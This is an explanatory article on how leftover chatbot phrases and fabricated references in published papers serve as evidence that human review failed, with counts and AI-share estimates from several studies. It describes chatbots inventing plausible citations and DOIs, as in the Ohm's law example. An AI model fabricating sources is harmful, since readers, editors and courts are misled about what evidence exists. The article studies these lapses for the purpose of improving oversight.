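# Traces of Unreviewed AI Text as a Measure of Lapsed Human Oversight

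## What a trace of unchecked AI text is

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers, lawyers and online sellers have used chatbots to draft text that they publish as their own. Readers expect a person to have checked such text, and professional rules often require it. Sometimes the published version shows that the check failed or never took place. A trace is a feature of a published text that points to AI output and that a person who had read or checked the text would normally have removed. Examples include a chatbot's remark to its user and a citation of a work that does not exist. Researchers and volunteers have searched for traces and counted them because skipped checks seldom leave any other public record.

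In a famous example from March 2024, the Elsevier journal *Surfaces and Interfaces* carried a paper on lithium metal batteries whose introduction began "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic:", with the first sentence about batteries following the colon without a space. In *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature*, an analysis of 500 papers and articles with similar signs, Glynn (2024) infers that someone asked a chatbot for an introduction and copied its preamble along with the answer. The journal eventually retracted the paper.

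Many people should have read that sentence before the public did. The paper had five authors. An editor had to accept it, normally on the advice of two or more peer reviewers. Typesetters then laid out the pages, and the authors had a last chance to read the proofs. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who hunts for flawed papers, asked publicly how the coauthors, editor-in-chief, reviewers and typesetters had all missed it. *ChatGPT writes the first sentence of an ElsevierConnect article* (Harris, 2024) reproduces his post. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Copy, paste, and embarrass yourself* (2025) attributes such cases to negligence by authors, reviewers and editors.

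That may be unfair to the reviewers. The publisher David Crotty pointed out in The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Latest Crisis* (2024) that authors can add text when they revise a paper, or even at the proof stage, and that reviewers of a revision may look only at the passages they asked the authors to change. Most journals also pay outside firms for typesetting, and many assume that those firms have done it properly. A copyeditor who commented on Crotty's article thought the explanation was simply that nobody reads the manuscript from start to finish at journals that don't hire copyeditors.

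### Why chatbots produce traces

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes text one word, or part of a word, at a time. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of text until it predicts well what comes next. To make a chatbot, they train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, so that it responds to requests as a helpful assistant would. Some traces come from the prediction, some from the further training, and some from the web page or app where the user reads the answer.

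The battery paper contained a leftover chatbot phrase, which is text that a chatbot addressed to its user, or a label from its interface, that someone pasted into a document by mistake. Courteous openings of this kind come from the further training, and Glynn compares them to the talk of customer-service staff. Volunteer editors have collected many more leftover phrases in Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing. A draft article from April 2026 still contained the instruction "Delete this section before submission". In June 2026, someone describing a change to an article pasted in a note from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that began "Claude responded: That last sentence is the killer". Chatbots also write templates with blanks that users sometimes forget to fill in. One Wikipedia edit from February 2026 gave a song's web address as "PASTE_SPOTIFY_TRACK_URL_HERE".

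Notices about a knowledge cutoff have a different origin. A model learns from text that its developers gathered up to a certain date. Older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which ran early versions of ChatGPT, had no knowledge of their own about anything later, so their developers trained them to warn users. A review article on a possible treatment for COVID-19 contains one such warning, "As of my last knowledge update in September 2023." The same caution led chatbots to refer users to better sources. An article about HIV in the journal *Medicine* recommended that its readers, many of whom are presumably doctors, speak with healthcare professionals.

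A chatbot may also refuse because its developers trained it to decline some requests or because it lacks the data to answer. In a case report about surgery on a four-month-old girl, the closing summary breaks off mid-sentence with "I'm very sorry, but I don't have access to real-time information".

The phrase "Regenerate response" was the label on a button next to each answer in early versions of ChatGPT, not text generated by the model. Users who selected a little too much of the page copied the label along with the answer. A correction to one medical paper explains that the authors had used ChatGPT to edit their English and had failed to remove the label "in their haste".

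Newer chatbots leave different traces. Wikipedia's editors now list cutoff notices and refusals as historical indicators, because recent models produce them much less often. Recent chatbots search the web and cite what they find. ChatGPT displays a citation as a link, but when a user pastes the answer elsewhere, a placeholder such as "turn0search0" can appear where the link was. Editors first noticed this in February 2025, according to an earlier version of Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing. ChatGPT may also add its name to the web addresses it cites, in a tracking tag of the kind website owners use to see where their visitors come from.

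The other main type of trace is the fabricated reference, a citation of a paper, case or other source that does not exist. Prediction itself produces these citations. References have a regular form, consisting of surnames, a title in the vocabulary of the field, a journal, a volume and page numbers, and a model can complete that form with likely words whether or not anyone wrote the work. For example, in an answer about Ohm's law, ChatGPT cited a 1967 article by C. L. Fortescue, who had died more than thirty years earlier. It also supplied a DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication, that belonged to something else.

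Any attentive reader can spot a leftover chatbot phrase. A fabricated reference looks normal, so the reader has to search for the source to discover that it doesn't exist. The two traces therefore reveal lapses in different kinds of checking, and a person can be diligent about one kind while neglecting the other.

### AI use, disclosure and checking

People who find a trace often conclude that the author used AI, that the author hid it, and that nobody checked the output. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

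Vocabulary is evidence of AI use. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* gives "delve" and "intricate" as examples of words that are hallmarks of ChatGPT's prose and have become more common in English. From shifts like these across many papers, researchers can estimate a collection's AI share, the fraction of its documents or sentences that AI wrote or substantially changed. Besançon (2025) adds in *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* that it is hard to distinguish an author who used a model to improve the English from one who had it write the whole article. If a researcher has a chatbot polish every sentence and then checks each one carefully, the paper will still raise the count of "delve". Word frequencies are therefore evidence only of AI use, and a collection with a high AI share may still have been checked very well.

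A tracking tag is also evidence of AI use, and for a single document it is much stronger evidence than vocabulary. But it doesn't show what the chatbot did. Wikipedia's editors caution that some people write their own text and use ChatGPT only to find sources. The tag is only weak evidence that checking was skipped, because a tagged link still works and someone who opened and read the source might see no reason to remove the tag.

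Whether an author disclosed AI use depends on what the author declared and what the publisher required. By Glynn's account, the major academic publishers came to agree that authors must declare AI use in writing. They did not agree on whether to permit it. According to Popular Science's *AI-generated nonsense is leaking into scientific journals*, the journals of *Science* prohibited AI text unless an editor had accepted it, while *JAMA* allowed it if the authors disclosed it. Elsevier allowed it if authors declared it when they submitted the paper. A leftover chatbot phrase in a paper without a declaration is thus good evidence of undisclosed use, but the phrase alone is evidence only that the author used AI.

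Unchecked AI text appears in papers whether or not they disclose the use of AI. A paper in the journal *Physica Scripta* had "Regenerate response" on its third page, and nobody caught it during two months of peer review. The publisher retracted the paper because its authors had not disclosed their use of ChatGPT, Fox News reported, but the phrase was at least as much a sign of inadequate review. The review article on COVID-19 had an erratum declaring the use of AI, yet the sentence about the "last knowledge update" was still there when Glynn looked at the article in 2024. In the discussion below Crotty's article, one commenter recalled that one of the suspect Elsevier papers contained a summary its authors had requested from ChatGPT, decided not to use, and pasted in by accident. Another commenter had seen no such statement from them. If the story is true, they arguably had nothing to disclose,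 but their proofreading still failed.

A leftover chatbot phrase is the best available evidence that nobody checked. It is hard to imagine a person reading the battery paper's first sentence attentively and leaving it in. But the phrase supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that, between pasting and publication, nobody read that passage with care and acted on what they saw. The authors may have checked their measurements repeatedly, or the named authors may never have handled the text. When Retraction Watch's *Signs of undeclared ChatGPT use in papers mounting* (2023) discussed how another such phrase had got past authors and journal, Cabanac suggested that a paper mill, a business that sells authorship of ready-made papers, might be involved.

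Still, a small lapse can point to a larger one. *PLOS ONE* published an education study with "Regenerate response" in its reference list. The phrase prompted the editors to check the whole list, and 18 of the 76 references appeared not to exist. Glynn observes that if the authors had copied the text slightly more carefully, the fabricated references might never have been found.

A fabricated reference also shows that nobody looked up the source, or that somebody did and let the citation stand. It is weaker evidence of AI use, because people and software also garble citations. Between 2018 and 2023, a flaw in Wikipedia's editing software caused editors to insert irrelevant medical papers by accident, and an article about rat livers was cited in a list of Disney television films. Counting that citation as a trace would be a false positive, which occurs when a document is flagged for an apparent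 trace that has another explanation. Leftover chatbot phrases can also produce false positives. Crotty searched a database of research articles for "Certainly, here is" and got ten results, but eight were about ChatGPT and had a good reason to contain the phrase.

The more serious problem is that a text without traces may be just as unchecked. Glynn notes that light proofreading is enough to remove a chatbot's remarks but not necessarily enough to find false statements. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps students write for Wikipedia, examined articles that AI-detection software had flagged and reported in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* that only 7% had fake sources. More than two-thirds failed verification, meaning they contained a plausible sentence that cited a real source, but the source did not contain the information. A search for fabricated references would have missed most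 of those articles.

### From draft to published trace

A trace enters a count only if four things happen in order. Someone uses AI to write or edit a draft, and the draft contains a trace. Everyone who reads the draft before publication misses or ignores the trace. Finally, someone outside the process finds and reports it.

The leak rate is the fraction of AI-assisted drafts that contain a given trace before anyone checks them. It depends on the software and its users' habits, and it varies between traces and over time. For example, cutoff notices became rarer because chatbots changed, so a fall in the number of published notices does not show that authors have become more careful.

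The catch rate of a review stage is the fraction of the traces reaching it that it removes. The survival rate is the fraction that pass, or one minus the catch rate. If an editor removes nine out of every ten traces, the catch rate is 90% and the survival rate is 10%. A trace that someone spots but nobody removes still counts as surviving. Pesquisa FAPESP describes a case in which Jacqueline Ewart, a professor of communication in Australia, advised a journal to reject a manuscript because she could not find several of its references, one of which named her as the author of a study she had never written. The manuscript then appeared in another journal, by her account with a single word of the title changed.

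Much of this checking is nominal review, meaning checking that a rule, signature or job title says has taken place, whether or not it did. Who is nominally responsible varies with the setting:

- For scientific papers it is above all the authors, who take responsibility for everything in the manuscript, including the accuracy of text and citations that came from a model. Editors and peer reviewers form a further layer.
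- For peer reviews it is the reviewer whom the journal or conference invited. An editor reads the review afterwards, but mainly in order to decide about the paper.
- For court filings it is the lawyer who signs. In United States federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure treats the signature as a certificate that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. The opposing side and the judge read the filing too, and they have reason to look up its citations.
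- For product listings it is the seller. The marketplace sets rules, but often no second person reads a listing before it goes online.

One hurried seller may therefore have missed a leftover phrase in a product listing, while five authors and a journal missed the sentence in the battery paper. The same number of traces in the two settings would not mean the same amount of failed checking.

The last step, discovery, also has gaps. Searchers find only the phrases they think to search for, in documents they can open. Journals sometimes delete a phrase from the online version without publishing a correction, and later searches can't find it. To turn even a complete count into a rate, we would have to divide it by the number of documents in which the trace could have appeared. Only papers written with AI could contain a chatbot's remark, and nobody has recorded how many there are. Crotty compared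 his few genuine hits with all of the nearly 5.7 million articles in the database for the period, which is a larger denominator, and the result was minute.

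## Chatbot phrases left in journal articles

In May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's public release, Guillaume Cabanac pointed out that an article on university students' responses to e-learning contained the words "Regenerate response". He posted his comment on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published papers. Since 2015, Cabanac had been looking for papers with concealed AI use, according to Futurism's *Paper retracted authors used ChatGPT*. He searched for the same two words elsewhere and kept finding them.

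By the time Cabanac spoke to Retraction Watch later that year, he had posted more than 30 such papers on PubPeer. He had left out predatory journals, which take authors' money and do little or no reviewing. He had also found nine papers with the phrase "As an AI language model, I". Cabanac did not object to the software. He isn't a native speaker of English, and he said he uses translation programs but reads the result and corrects the mistakes. He was astonished that editors and reviewers had missed a phrase that he, an outsider to publishing, recognised at once.

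Retraction Watch, a website that reports on withdrawn papers, used Cabanac's method to compile a public list. It had 77 entries in March 2024 and, according to the site's *Weekend reads* (2024), nearly 100 papers that May. Two years later, the list, *Papers and peer reviews with evidence of ChatGPT writing*, still had only 92 papers, along with two peer reviews and one author's reply to reviewers. The 92 include preprints, student theses and book chapters, and count the e-learning article twice.

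Alex Glynn, who teaches research literacy at the University of Louisville and used to manage a medical journal, built a larger collection called Academ-AI. Glynn's November 2024 analysis covers the first 500 examples, and a revision a year later covers 768. eDiscovery Today's *AI Use in Academic Papers* (2025) reported that the website had 772 examples by late August 2025, made up of 633 journal articles, 111 conference papers and 28 books or chapters. The 2024 analysis left out books and chapters.

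Academ-AI grew by about half while the Retraction Watch list hardly grew. The curators were searching much the same literature, so the difference presumably comes from how much time they spent searching. We can't tell from the size of either collection whether traces were becoming more common.

### The first 500 examples

Glynn searched Google Scholar for typical chatbot phrases, such as "certainly, here are" and "as an AI language model". He added papers from the Retraction Watch list and then examined every result by hand. He included a journal article or conference paper in the dataset if it contained wording characteristic of a chatbot, or if its authors or publisher had stated that the authors used AI without declaring it.

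Glynn left out documents in which the context justified the phrase, and all books, preprints and technical reports. He also dropped papers from before 2022 if a reputable index such as PubMed confirmed the date. This left 449 journal articles and 51 conference papers. He then used a program to sort the suspicious passages by kind of wording, and checked by hand where keywords were too crude.

| Wording | Share of the 500 documents |
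|---|---|
| First-person singular ("I", "my") | 55.2% |
| Mention of a knowledge cutoff or last update | 49.0% |
| "Certainly, here is" or "Certainly, here are" | 31.8% |
| Advice to consult more recent or authoritative sources | 20.6% |
| Addressing the user as "you" | 13.8% |
| "Regenerate response" | 11.6% |
| Self-description as a language model | 8.6% |
| Apology for lacking access to data | 8.6% |

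The shares add up to more than 100% because one passage can have several of these features. For example, "As of my last knowledge update" uses the first-person singular and mentions an update. The first-person singular points to a chatbot because papers with several authors rarely use "I". Where a paper had only one author, Glynn confirmed from the context that "I" referred to the chatbot.

The table describes Glynn's collection and does not give leak rates. He could find only what he searched for, and a search for "certainly, here are" fills a collection with papers containing "certainly". Other search phrases would have produced a different collection.

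Major academic publishers produced 20.8% of the documents, all in journals and conferences that required authors to declare AI use. They published only 13.1% of the journal articles, including 5.1% from Elsevier and 2.2% from Springer, but 88.2% of the conference papers, nearly all of which came from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). The IEEE still led in August 2025, when eDiscovery Today counted 90 examples from it and 34 from Elsevier.

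Of the journal articles, 62 appeared in journals that had no confirmed ISSN, the serial number that identifies a periodical, or that used another journal's number. A trace in such a journal is weak evidence that an editor's check failed, because there may not have been a check. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's 2023 article claimed that some publishers just run manuscripts through a formatting program without anyone reading them.

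### Fees and citations

Many open-access journals charge authors a fee for each article. Glynn compared the journals in his dataset with others in the Directory of Open Access Journals and found that 84.8% of those in his dataset charged a fee, compared with 34.3% of the others. Among journals with fees, the median fee was $1,982 for those in the dataset and $842 for the others. In a database of citation scores, recent papers in the dataset's journals received a median of 2.98 citations each, compared with 1.19 for papers in other journals. Glynn calls this paradoxical, because the journals that let chatbot phrases through are paid more for editorial work and have more influence.

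Glynn's comparison doesn't rule out journal size as an explanation. Among journals in the citation database, those found to have published chatbot phrases had a median of 363 documents in 2023, while the others had a median of 42. A journal that publishes eight or nine times as many papers has eight or nine times as many chances to let a phrase through, even if its editors are just as careful. If larger journals also tend to be expensive and well cited, size could produce Glynn's result even if all the journals checked equally well. Showing that expensive journals check less well would require comparing traces per paper published, but Glynn treated each journal as a single observation.

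The finding also concerns a small part of the collection. Only 33 of the 345 journals were in the open-access directory and 70 in the citation database. The median fee was $150 across all the articles for which Glynn could establish one. The typical example in Academ-AI comes from a cheap, little-known journal, and the expensive journals are of interest mainly because their publishers promise more.

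### Strzelecki's search of ranked journals

Artur Strzelecki, a professor at the University of Economics in Katowice, Poland, wanted to know how widely such phrases had spread in respected journals. According to the news service Science in Poland, he too searched Google Scholar for typical ChatGPT wording, but he kept only papers that neither mentioned ChatGPT nor declared its use. This rule removes most false positives, since a paper that quotes a chatbot normally names it. It probably also discards a few genuine traces in papers about ChatGPT, so it tends to undercount.

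The "Regenerate response" label alone turned up more than a hundred times. Strzelecki then restricted the search to the most-cited half of journals in Scopus, a large database of peer-reviewed literature, which left 89 papers. Glynn's collection had only 82 articles from journals of any rank in a citation database that draws on Scopus. The two men may have applied different criteria, but Glynn's searches probably missed some papers.

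Strzelecki's article appeared in *Learned Publishing* in January 2025. According to its abstract, reproduced in *As of My Last Knowledge Update* (Price, 2025), most of the papers were in medicine and computer science, with others in fields such as education, economics and environmental science. Papers in other indexed journals had already cited many of them. Researchers are supposed to read what they cite, so each citation should mean that one more person could have noticed the phrase and reported it. Some may have noticed it and cited the paper anyway for an unrelated result, while others probably read only the abstract.

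### How rare are the phrases?

David Crotty objected in The Scholarly Kitchen in March 2024 that even a few hundred papers is a small number in a literature of millions. By then, the battery paper had led many people to search for similar phrases. Most used Google Scholar, which Crotty pointed out includes almost anything on the internet that has an abstract and some references. He preferred Dimensions, a more selective database, and looked only at research articles published since ChatGPT's release.

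Besides the ten articles with "Certainly, here is", Crotty found six with "as of my last knowledge update", four of them about ChatGPT, and three with "I don't have access to real-time data", all three about AI. Only four of the 19 hits were suspicious. With 5.7 million articles in the database, that is an error rate of about 0.00007%, or one article in 1.4 million.

Crotty also made an estimate from the Retraction Watch list. He excluded 32 preprints, book chapters and conference papers from its 77 entries and arrived at 0.00056%. He seems to have divided the wrong number, because that is the figure for the 32 entries he excluded. The 45 he kept would give 0.00079%, or about one article in 127,000. The correction doesn't hurt his argument, since the rate is still tiny.

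Crotty's lower figure is more doubtful. He did not search for "Regenerate response", although Cabanac had reported more than 30 papers containing it months earlier. He searched for "real-time data", but the case report on the four-month-old girl contains "real-time information", so his search would have missed it. In any case, Dimensions had apparently not yet indexed that paper or the battery paper.

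Crotty does not state whether he searched the full text of the articles or only their titles and abstracts. He probably searched at least some full texts, because a paper about ChatGPT is unlikely to quote "Certainly, here is" in its abstract. But if Dimensions lacked the full text of some of the 5.7 million articles, his search could not have found a phrase in the body of those articles, so they don't belong in the denominator.

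The number of papers found depends heavily on the database. In the same month, 404 Media's *Scientific Journals Are Publishing Papers With AI-Generated Text* reported 115 Google Scholar results for "As of my last knowledge update", a phrase Crotty had found in six articles. Some of the 115 were presumably studies of ChatGPT, as were four of Crotty's six. However, 404 Media noticed that the months and years mentioned in the papers matched the dates of ChatGPT's real updates, which suggests that ChatGPT wrote the phrase. Popular Science described AI text as littering the output of paper mills and reaching "even some peer-reviewed publications". Crotty's low rate for selected journals is compatible with 404 Media's many results from elsewhere.

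Glynn points out that light proofreading removes these phrases. A better reply to Crotty is therefore that the count is a lower bound on lapsed oversight. It includes papers whose authors did not even skim the pasted text, but misses those whose authors skimmed it, deleted the word "Certainly" and checked nothing else.

Crotty largely accepts this. In the discussion below his article, he wrote that the few papers with obvious tells mattered less than the many authors who were "less sloppy and probably using these tools". AI-assisted papers far outnumber those with leftover phrases. The librarian Andrew Gray estimated from changes in vocabulary that at least 60,000 papers published in 2023 may have involved a language model, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing*. Authors rarely disclose this use. Price (2026), in *Academic Journals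 AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, reproduces the abstract of a study that found explicit disclosures in only 76 of 75,000 papers published since 2023.

A count of these papers is a minimum only if someone has sorted them by hand. A raw number of search results, such as 404 Media's 115, can be too high because some papers legitimately quote a chatbot.

This lower bound may also fall for reasons unrelated to better checking. Glynn worries that once the telltale phrases are widely known, unscrupulous authors will disguise AI text, which takes moderate effort, rather than validate it, which takes much more. Crotty recommends that journals screen for the phrases automatically, and at several stages, since authors can add text late. That seems sensible and would probably have spared Elsevier some embarrassment, but it would also reduce the number of published traces even if nobody read the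 papers more carefully.

### Papers that seem older than ChatGPT

Some of the suspicious phrases appear in papers dated before ChatGPT's release. This seems to be a problem for the whole method, because if people wrote these phrases before they could copy them from a chatbot, they may still be writing them now.

In some cases, people said these phrases themselves. According to Science in Poland, Strzelecki found that a few of his phrases had appeared sporadically in earlier years, mostly in qualitative studies that quote dialogue. An interviewee might well begin an answer with "certainly, here is". These papers are false positives, and a person who reads the passage can easily recognise them.

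The early papers in Academ-AI need a different explanation, because Glynn had already examined the passages and judged that a chatbot wrote them. There are 34 of these papers, or 6.8% of the dataset. Glynn excluded an early paper only if a reputable index confirmed its date, since an unscrupulous publisher can falsify a date on its own website. The dates of the 34 papers therefore rest only on the publishers' word and are most likely wrong, though Glynn does not demonstrate this for each paper. A cutoff notice could settle individual cases, since a paper written in 2019 could not mention a knowledge update in 2021.

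Wrong dates may also explain an odd result in Scientific American. The magazine searched several databases for "as of my last knowledge update" and found it once in 2020 and 136 times in 2022. It presented the rise as a sign of ChatGPT's influence, but ChatGPT was available only in the last month of 2022, which is hardly enough time to write and publish 136 documents. The magazine cautioned that it could not filter out studies of AI models and that the databases contain more than peer-reviewed articles. Neither caveat explains the 2022 count, because studies of ChatGPT could not have appeared before its release either. Perhaps journals that were running late assigned new papers to old issues, or perhaps the magazine printed the wrong year. Either way, the count is poor evidence of when the phrases began to spread.

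### What one button label led to

A leftover phrase may do little harm in itself. Glynn compares "Regenerate response" in a reference list to a slight misspelling. But in the education study in *PLOS ONE*, the phrase exposed problems that discredited the paper.

The study compared blended learning, which mixes online and classroom teaching, with traditional instruction. The journal published it in March 2024 and retracted it on 18 April. *Retraction* (2024) cites concerns about undisclosed AI use. The editors could not verify 18 of the study's 76 references, and another six appeared to contain errors. The first and corresponding authors replied that the only AI tool they had used was Grammarly, to improve the language, but that would not easily explain the ChatGPT button label in the text.

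The authors then supplied replacement references, several of which did not appear to support the statements in the article. This is perhaps more damaging than the original errors, because someone who has read a source and garbled the citation can usually find it again. Authors who replace a citation with a source that doesn't fit probably had no source when they wrote the statement.

The editors also found a problem with the ethics approval. The research took place in Pakistan, but the article mentioned approval only from Soochow University. The authors said they had sought permission from the Pakistani authorities before starting, but the approval documents they sent were dated January 2023, after they had begun recruiting participants.

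Elsevier told Scientific American that it regretted the situation with the battery paper and was investigating how the sentence had "slipped through". The paper was later retracted for reasons that included duplicated text and images as well as suspected undisclosed use of AI, according to Times Higher Education's *We must set the rules for AI use in scientific writing*.

In both cases, an obvious mistake gave editors a reason to look for less obvious ones. Two papers are too few to show how often such a search finds anything, and a journal that finds nothing has little reason to announce it. Editors don't always need a leftover phrase to start looking. In July 2026 *PLOS One* retracted a machine-learning paper over its AI policy and eight references that could not be found, and *Retraction* (2026) does not mention a leftover phrase.

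### Corrections, some of them silent

Most journals take no visible action on the traces they publish. Only 15 (3.0%) of the 500 documents in Glynn's analysis had changed after publication. Journals retracted six, formally corrected five and altered five without a formal notice; one article is in both of the last two groups. One journal acted within three days on an article it retracted over AI-generated figures, including an anatomically impossible rat, but the median delay for formal notices was 104 days.

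Only one of the five formal corrections brought the article into line with its publisher's policy on declaring AI. In another, the journal announced that it had updated the acknowledgements to disclose the use of ChatGPT, but Glynn found no disclosure in the article, and the chatbot's text was still there. Springer Nature eventually retracted the soil-remediation paper, priced at 40 euros, that had prompted Retraction Watch's 2023 article. The retraction notice mentioned "nonstandard phrases" but not AI.

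Journals also change articles silently for reasons unrelated to AI. René Aquarius, a biomedical scientist in the Netherlands, and colleagues including Glynn and Cabanac documented 131 silent corrections of all kinds, as reported in Chemistry World's *‘Stealth corrections’ uncovered in scientific journals, raising transparency concerns*. The five silent corrections in Academ-AI all involved "Regenerate response". When a journal deletes that phrase and does nothing else, it also removes the reason to examine the rest of the paper.

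*African Security Review* republished an editorial with a note about "minor changes" that did not affect the academic content, but didn't specify them. Glynn still counts this as a silent correction because readers couldn't judge the changes for themselves.

The e-learning article that Cabanac reported in May 2023 was changed in this way at least twice. The journal removed "Regenerate response" without publishing a correction, and according to Pesquisa FAPESP, the case had no consequences for anyone. By September 2024, the online version had a new statement saying that the authors had used AI only for proofreading and that the ideas and content were their own. That statement was gone by 20 November.

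## Estimates of how much scientific text AI writes

To calculate how often authors leave chatbot phrases in AI-assisted papers, researchers need to know how many papers involve AI. For example, 100 papers with leftover phrases in one year would be one in ten if authors used AI for 1,000 papers that year, but one in 10,000 if they used it for a million. Crotty had to divide by all articles because nobody knew how many involved AI. Estimates of the AI share are an attempt to supply that number. Andrew Gray told Scientific American that the words chatbots overuse give a better sense of the problem's scale than any phrase a careless author might copy.

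The AI share has to be estimated from a whole collection of papers, because nobody can get it by sorting them one at a time. People wrote "intricate" long before 2022, so finding the word in a paper doesn't show that AI wrote any of it. But if twice as many papers suddenly contain it, we can estimate how many papers changed without knowing which ones. Epidemiologists similarly compare deaths in a pandemic with deaths in normal years, without establishing what killed each person.

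### Counting excess words

That comparison inspired Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*. They took 15.1 million abstracts, published from 2010 to 2024, from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. For each word, they calculated the fraction of each year's abstracts that contained it at least once. They then projected a 2024 frequency from those of 2021 and 2022, leaving out 2023 because chatbots might already have affected it:

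expected frequency in 2024 = frequency in 2022 + 2 × (frequency in 2022 − frequency in 2021)

excess = observed frequency in 2024 − expected frequency in 2024

If a word became rarer between 2021 and 2022, they assumed that it would stay at its 2022 level, which keeps the excess low.

For example, if a word appears in 10% of abstracts in 2021 and 11% in 2022, it should reach 13% in 2024 at that pace. If it actually appears in 18%, the excess is five percentage points, and at least 5% of abstracts presumably went through a chatbot. In the actual data, "potential" had an excess of 5.2 points. "Delves" was 28 times as common as expected, but it is too rare to account for many abstracts.

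The excess is a minimum because it misses AI-edited abstracts in which the chatbot did not use the word and those in which the author would have used it anyway. Combining words reduces the first problem. A set of 291 rare words gave a minimum of 13.6%, and a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "additionally", gave 13.4%. Kobak and colleagues averaged the two to get 13.5%, which amounts to at least 200,000 papers a year.

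Vocabulary also changes for other reasons, most obviously when a new subject appears. In 2021, "covid" and "pandemic" were far more common than expected from earlier years. However, almost all the words that rose during the pandemic were related to it, whereas 379 of the 454 words with unusual growth in 2024 were style words that could appear in a paper on any topic. It is hard to think of an event other than the arrival of chatbots that would make researchers in every field start using words like "showcasing".

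The minimum was about 5% for the United Kingdom and Australia and 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan. It was 7% for *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* together, but 25% for *Sensors*, a journal from the open-access publisher MDPI. Kobak and colleagues warn that native English speakers may use chatbots just as often but be better at noticing and removing unnatural words. This complicates using the figure as a denominator. An author who rereads and rewords a chatbot's draft has done some checking, and the rewording can remove the paper from the count. The measured AI share is therefore biased towards text that people left mostly unchanged.

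### Fitting a mixture

Another way to estimate the AI share is to find out how often AI uses each word and work out what blend of human and AI text would produce the collection. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, did this for papers, having first developed the method on peer reviews. They write the blend as

collection = (1 − α) × human text + α × AI text

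where α is the AI share. Suppose that a word appears in 2% of human sentences and 10% of AI sentences. If it appears in 4% of the collection's sentences, it has covered a quarter of the distance from 2% to 10%, so α is 25%. Another word might appear in 5% of human sentences, 9% of AI sentences and 5.8% of the collection, which gives 20%. The words will never agree exactly. The method therefore uses the whole vocabulary and chooses the single α that makes the observed sentences most probable, a procedure that statisticians call maximum likelihood estimation.

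The human frequencies came from papers written in 2020. To get the AI frequencies, Liang and colleagues had a language model reduce human paragraphs to outlines and then write new paragraphs from the outlines. The two versions covered the same content, so they should differ mostly in style. A scientist might plausibly use a chatbot in a similar way.

The study used 1,121,912 papers from January 2020 to September 2024. Most were preprints from arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computing, and bioRxiv, which covers biology. The rest came from 15 journals in the Nature portfolio. The estimates for November 2022 are a useful check because ChatGPT came out on the last day of that month, so the true figure should have been close to zero.

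| Papers | November 2022 | Abstracts, September 2024 | Introductions, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 2.4% | 22.5% | 19.6% |
| Electrical engineering and systems science | 2.9% | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Nature portfolio | 3.4% | 8.9% | 9.4% |
| Mathematics | 2.5% | 7.7% | 4.1% |

So two or three percentage points of each later estimate are probably false positives. Liang and colleagues also tested the method on mixtures of human and AI sentences with known AI shares from 0% to 25%, and its error was always below 3.5 points. It tended to overestimate small shares and underestimate large ones.

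These figures are shares of sentences, not papers, so 22.5% could mean that a chatbot rewrote a sentence or two in most abstracts or that it wrote nearly a quarter of the abstracts entirely. Light editing also has little effect on the estimates, which rose by only about one percentage point when Liang and colleagues had a language model proofread a thousand abstracts from each of several fields.

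The main weakness of mixture models is that they rely on AI text generated for the study, while scientists may use different language models and prompts. Two research groups applied mixture models to computer science abstracts from early 2024. Liang's group estimated the AI-written share at 18%, and the other group estimated it at 35%.

Liang and colleagues found slightly higher shares among computer scientists who post many preprints. In September 2024, the estimate was 22.9% for first authors who had posted at least three in 2023 and 20.0% for the rest. Shorter papers and those in crowded research areas also had higher shares. The researchers suggest that pressure to publish quickly may be responsible. People in a hurry may also check less, but the study did not include a check for errors.

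### Why the early estimates were so low

The estimate of at least 60,000 papers comes from *ChatGPT "contamination"* (Gray, March 2024). Gray searched Dimensions, the database Crotty used, for 24 adjectives and adverbs taken from the study of peer reviews by Liang's group. The share of articles containing "intricate" rose by 117% in 2023, while the shares for control words such as "blue" hardly changed. Gray allowed generously for normal growth and counted the articles above that level. This excess was between 1.15% and 1.63% of the year's articles, depending on how he grouped the words.

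This estimate was based on the excess use of a small number of words, so it is a minimum. Some of the words, such as "commendable", suit a reviewer's praise better than a research paper. About a quarter of the articles had no searchable full text but still counted in the denominator. Above all, papers take months to publish, so authors must have written many of the 2023 articles before they had ChatGPT.

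Desaire, Isom and Hua (2024), in *Almost Nobody Is Using ChatGPT to Write Academic Science Papers (Yet)*, judged documents individually. Using 23 features of style, they trained a program on 1,000 human introductions from ten MDPI journals and 1,000 versions that ChatGPT had rewritten. The program wrongly flagged about 1% of introductions from 2022 as AI text. After subtracting these false positives, they found that ChatGPT had written or heavily edited about 1% of introductions from around January 2024, with an overall range of 1% to 3%.

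The program detected more than 85% of introductions that ChatGPT had written from scratch, but only about 30% of those in which it had only edited the grammar. The program also averaged its scores over all the paragraphs of an introduction, so it would usually miss one AI paragraph among four human ones. Desaire and colleagues found a share of 1.2% in *Sensors* in late 2023. If every author who used ChatGPT had asked only for grammar edits, the true figure would be about 4%, still far below the 25% that Kobak and colleagues found in the same journal's abstracts for 2024. Growth over the year must explain some of the gap, and authors may be more likely to use a chatbot on abstracts than on introductions. The description "almost nobody" was probably too strong even at the time.

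### Newer and higher estimates

A later study, *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025), counted articles that contained at least two of eight marker words. The 2024 count was about 730,000 higher than past growth would predict, an excess equal to 12% of all articles that year. The same calculation for colour words gave an excess of almost exactly zero, so better indexing of full texts can't explain the rise.

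Kyle Siler of the University of Toronto reached a much higher figure. He scored 7.3 million articles from four publishers on how often they used 228 words that had become more common since 2022. Siler estimated that AI had influenced 12% of the articles published in 2023 and 57% of those published in 2025.

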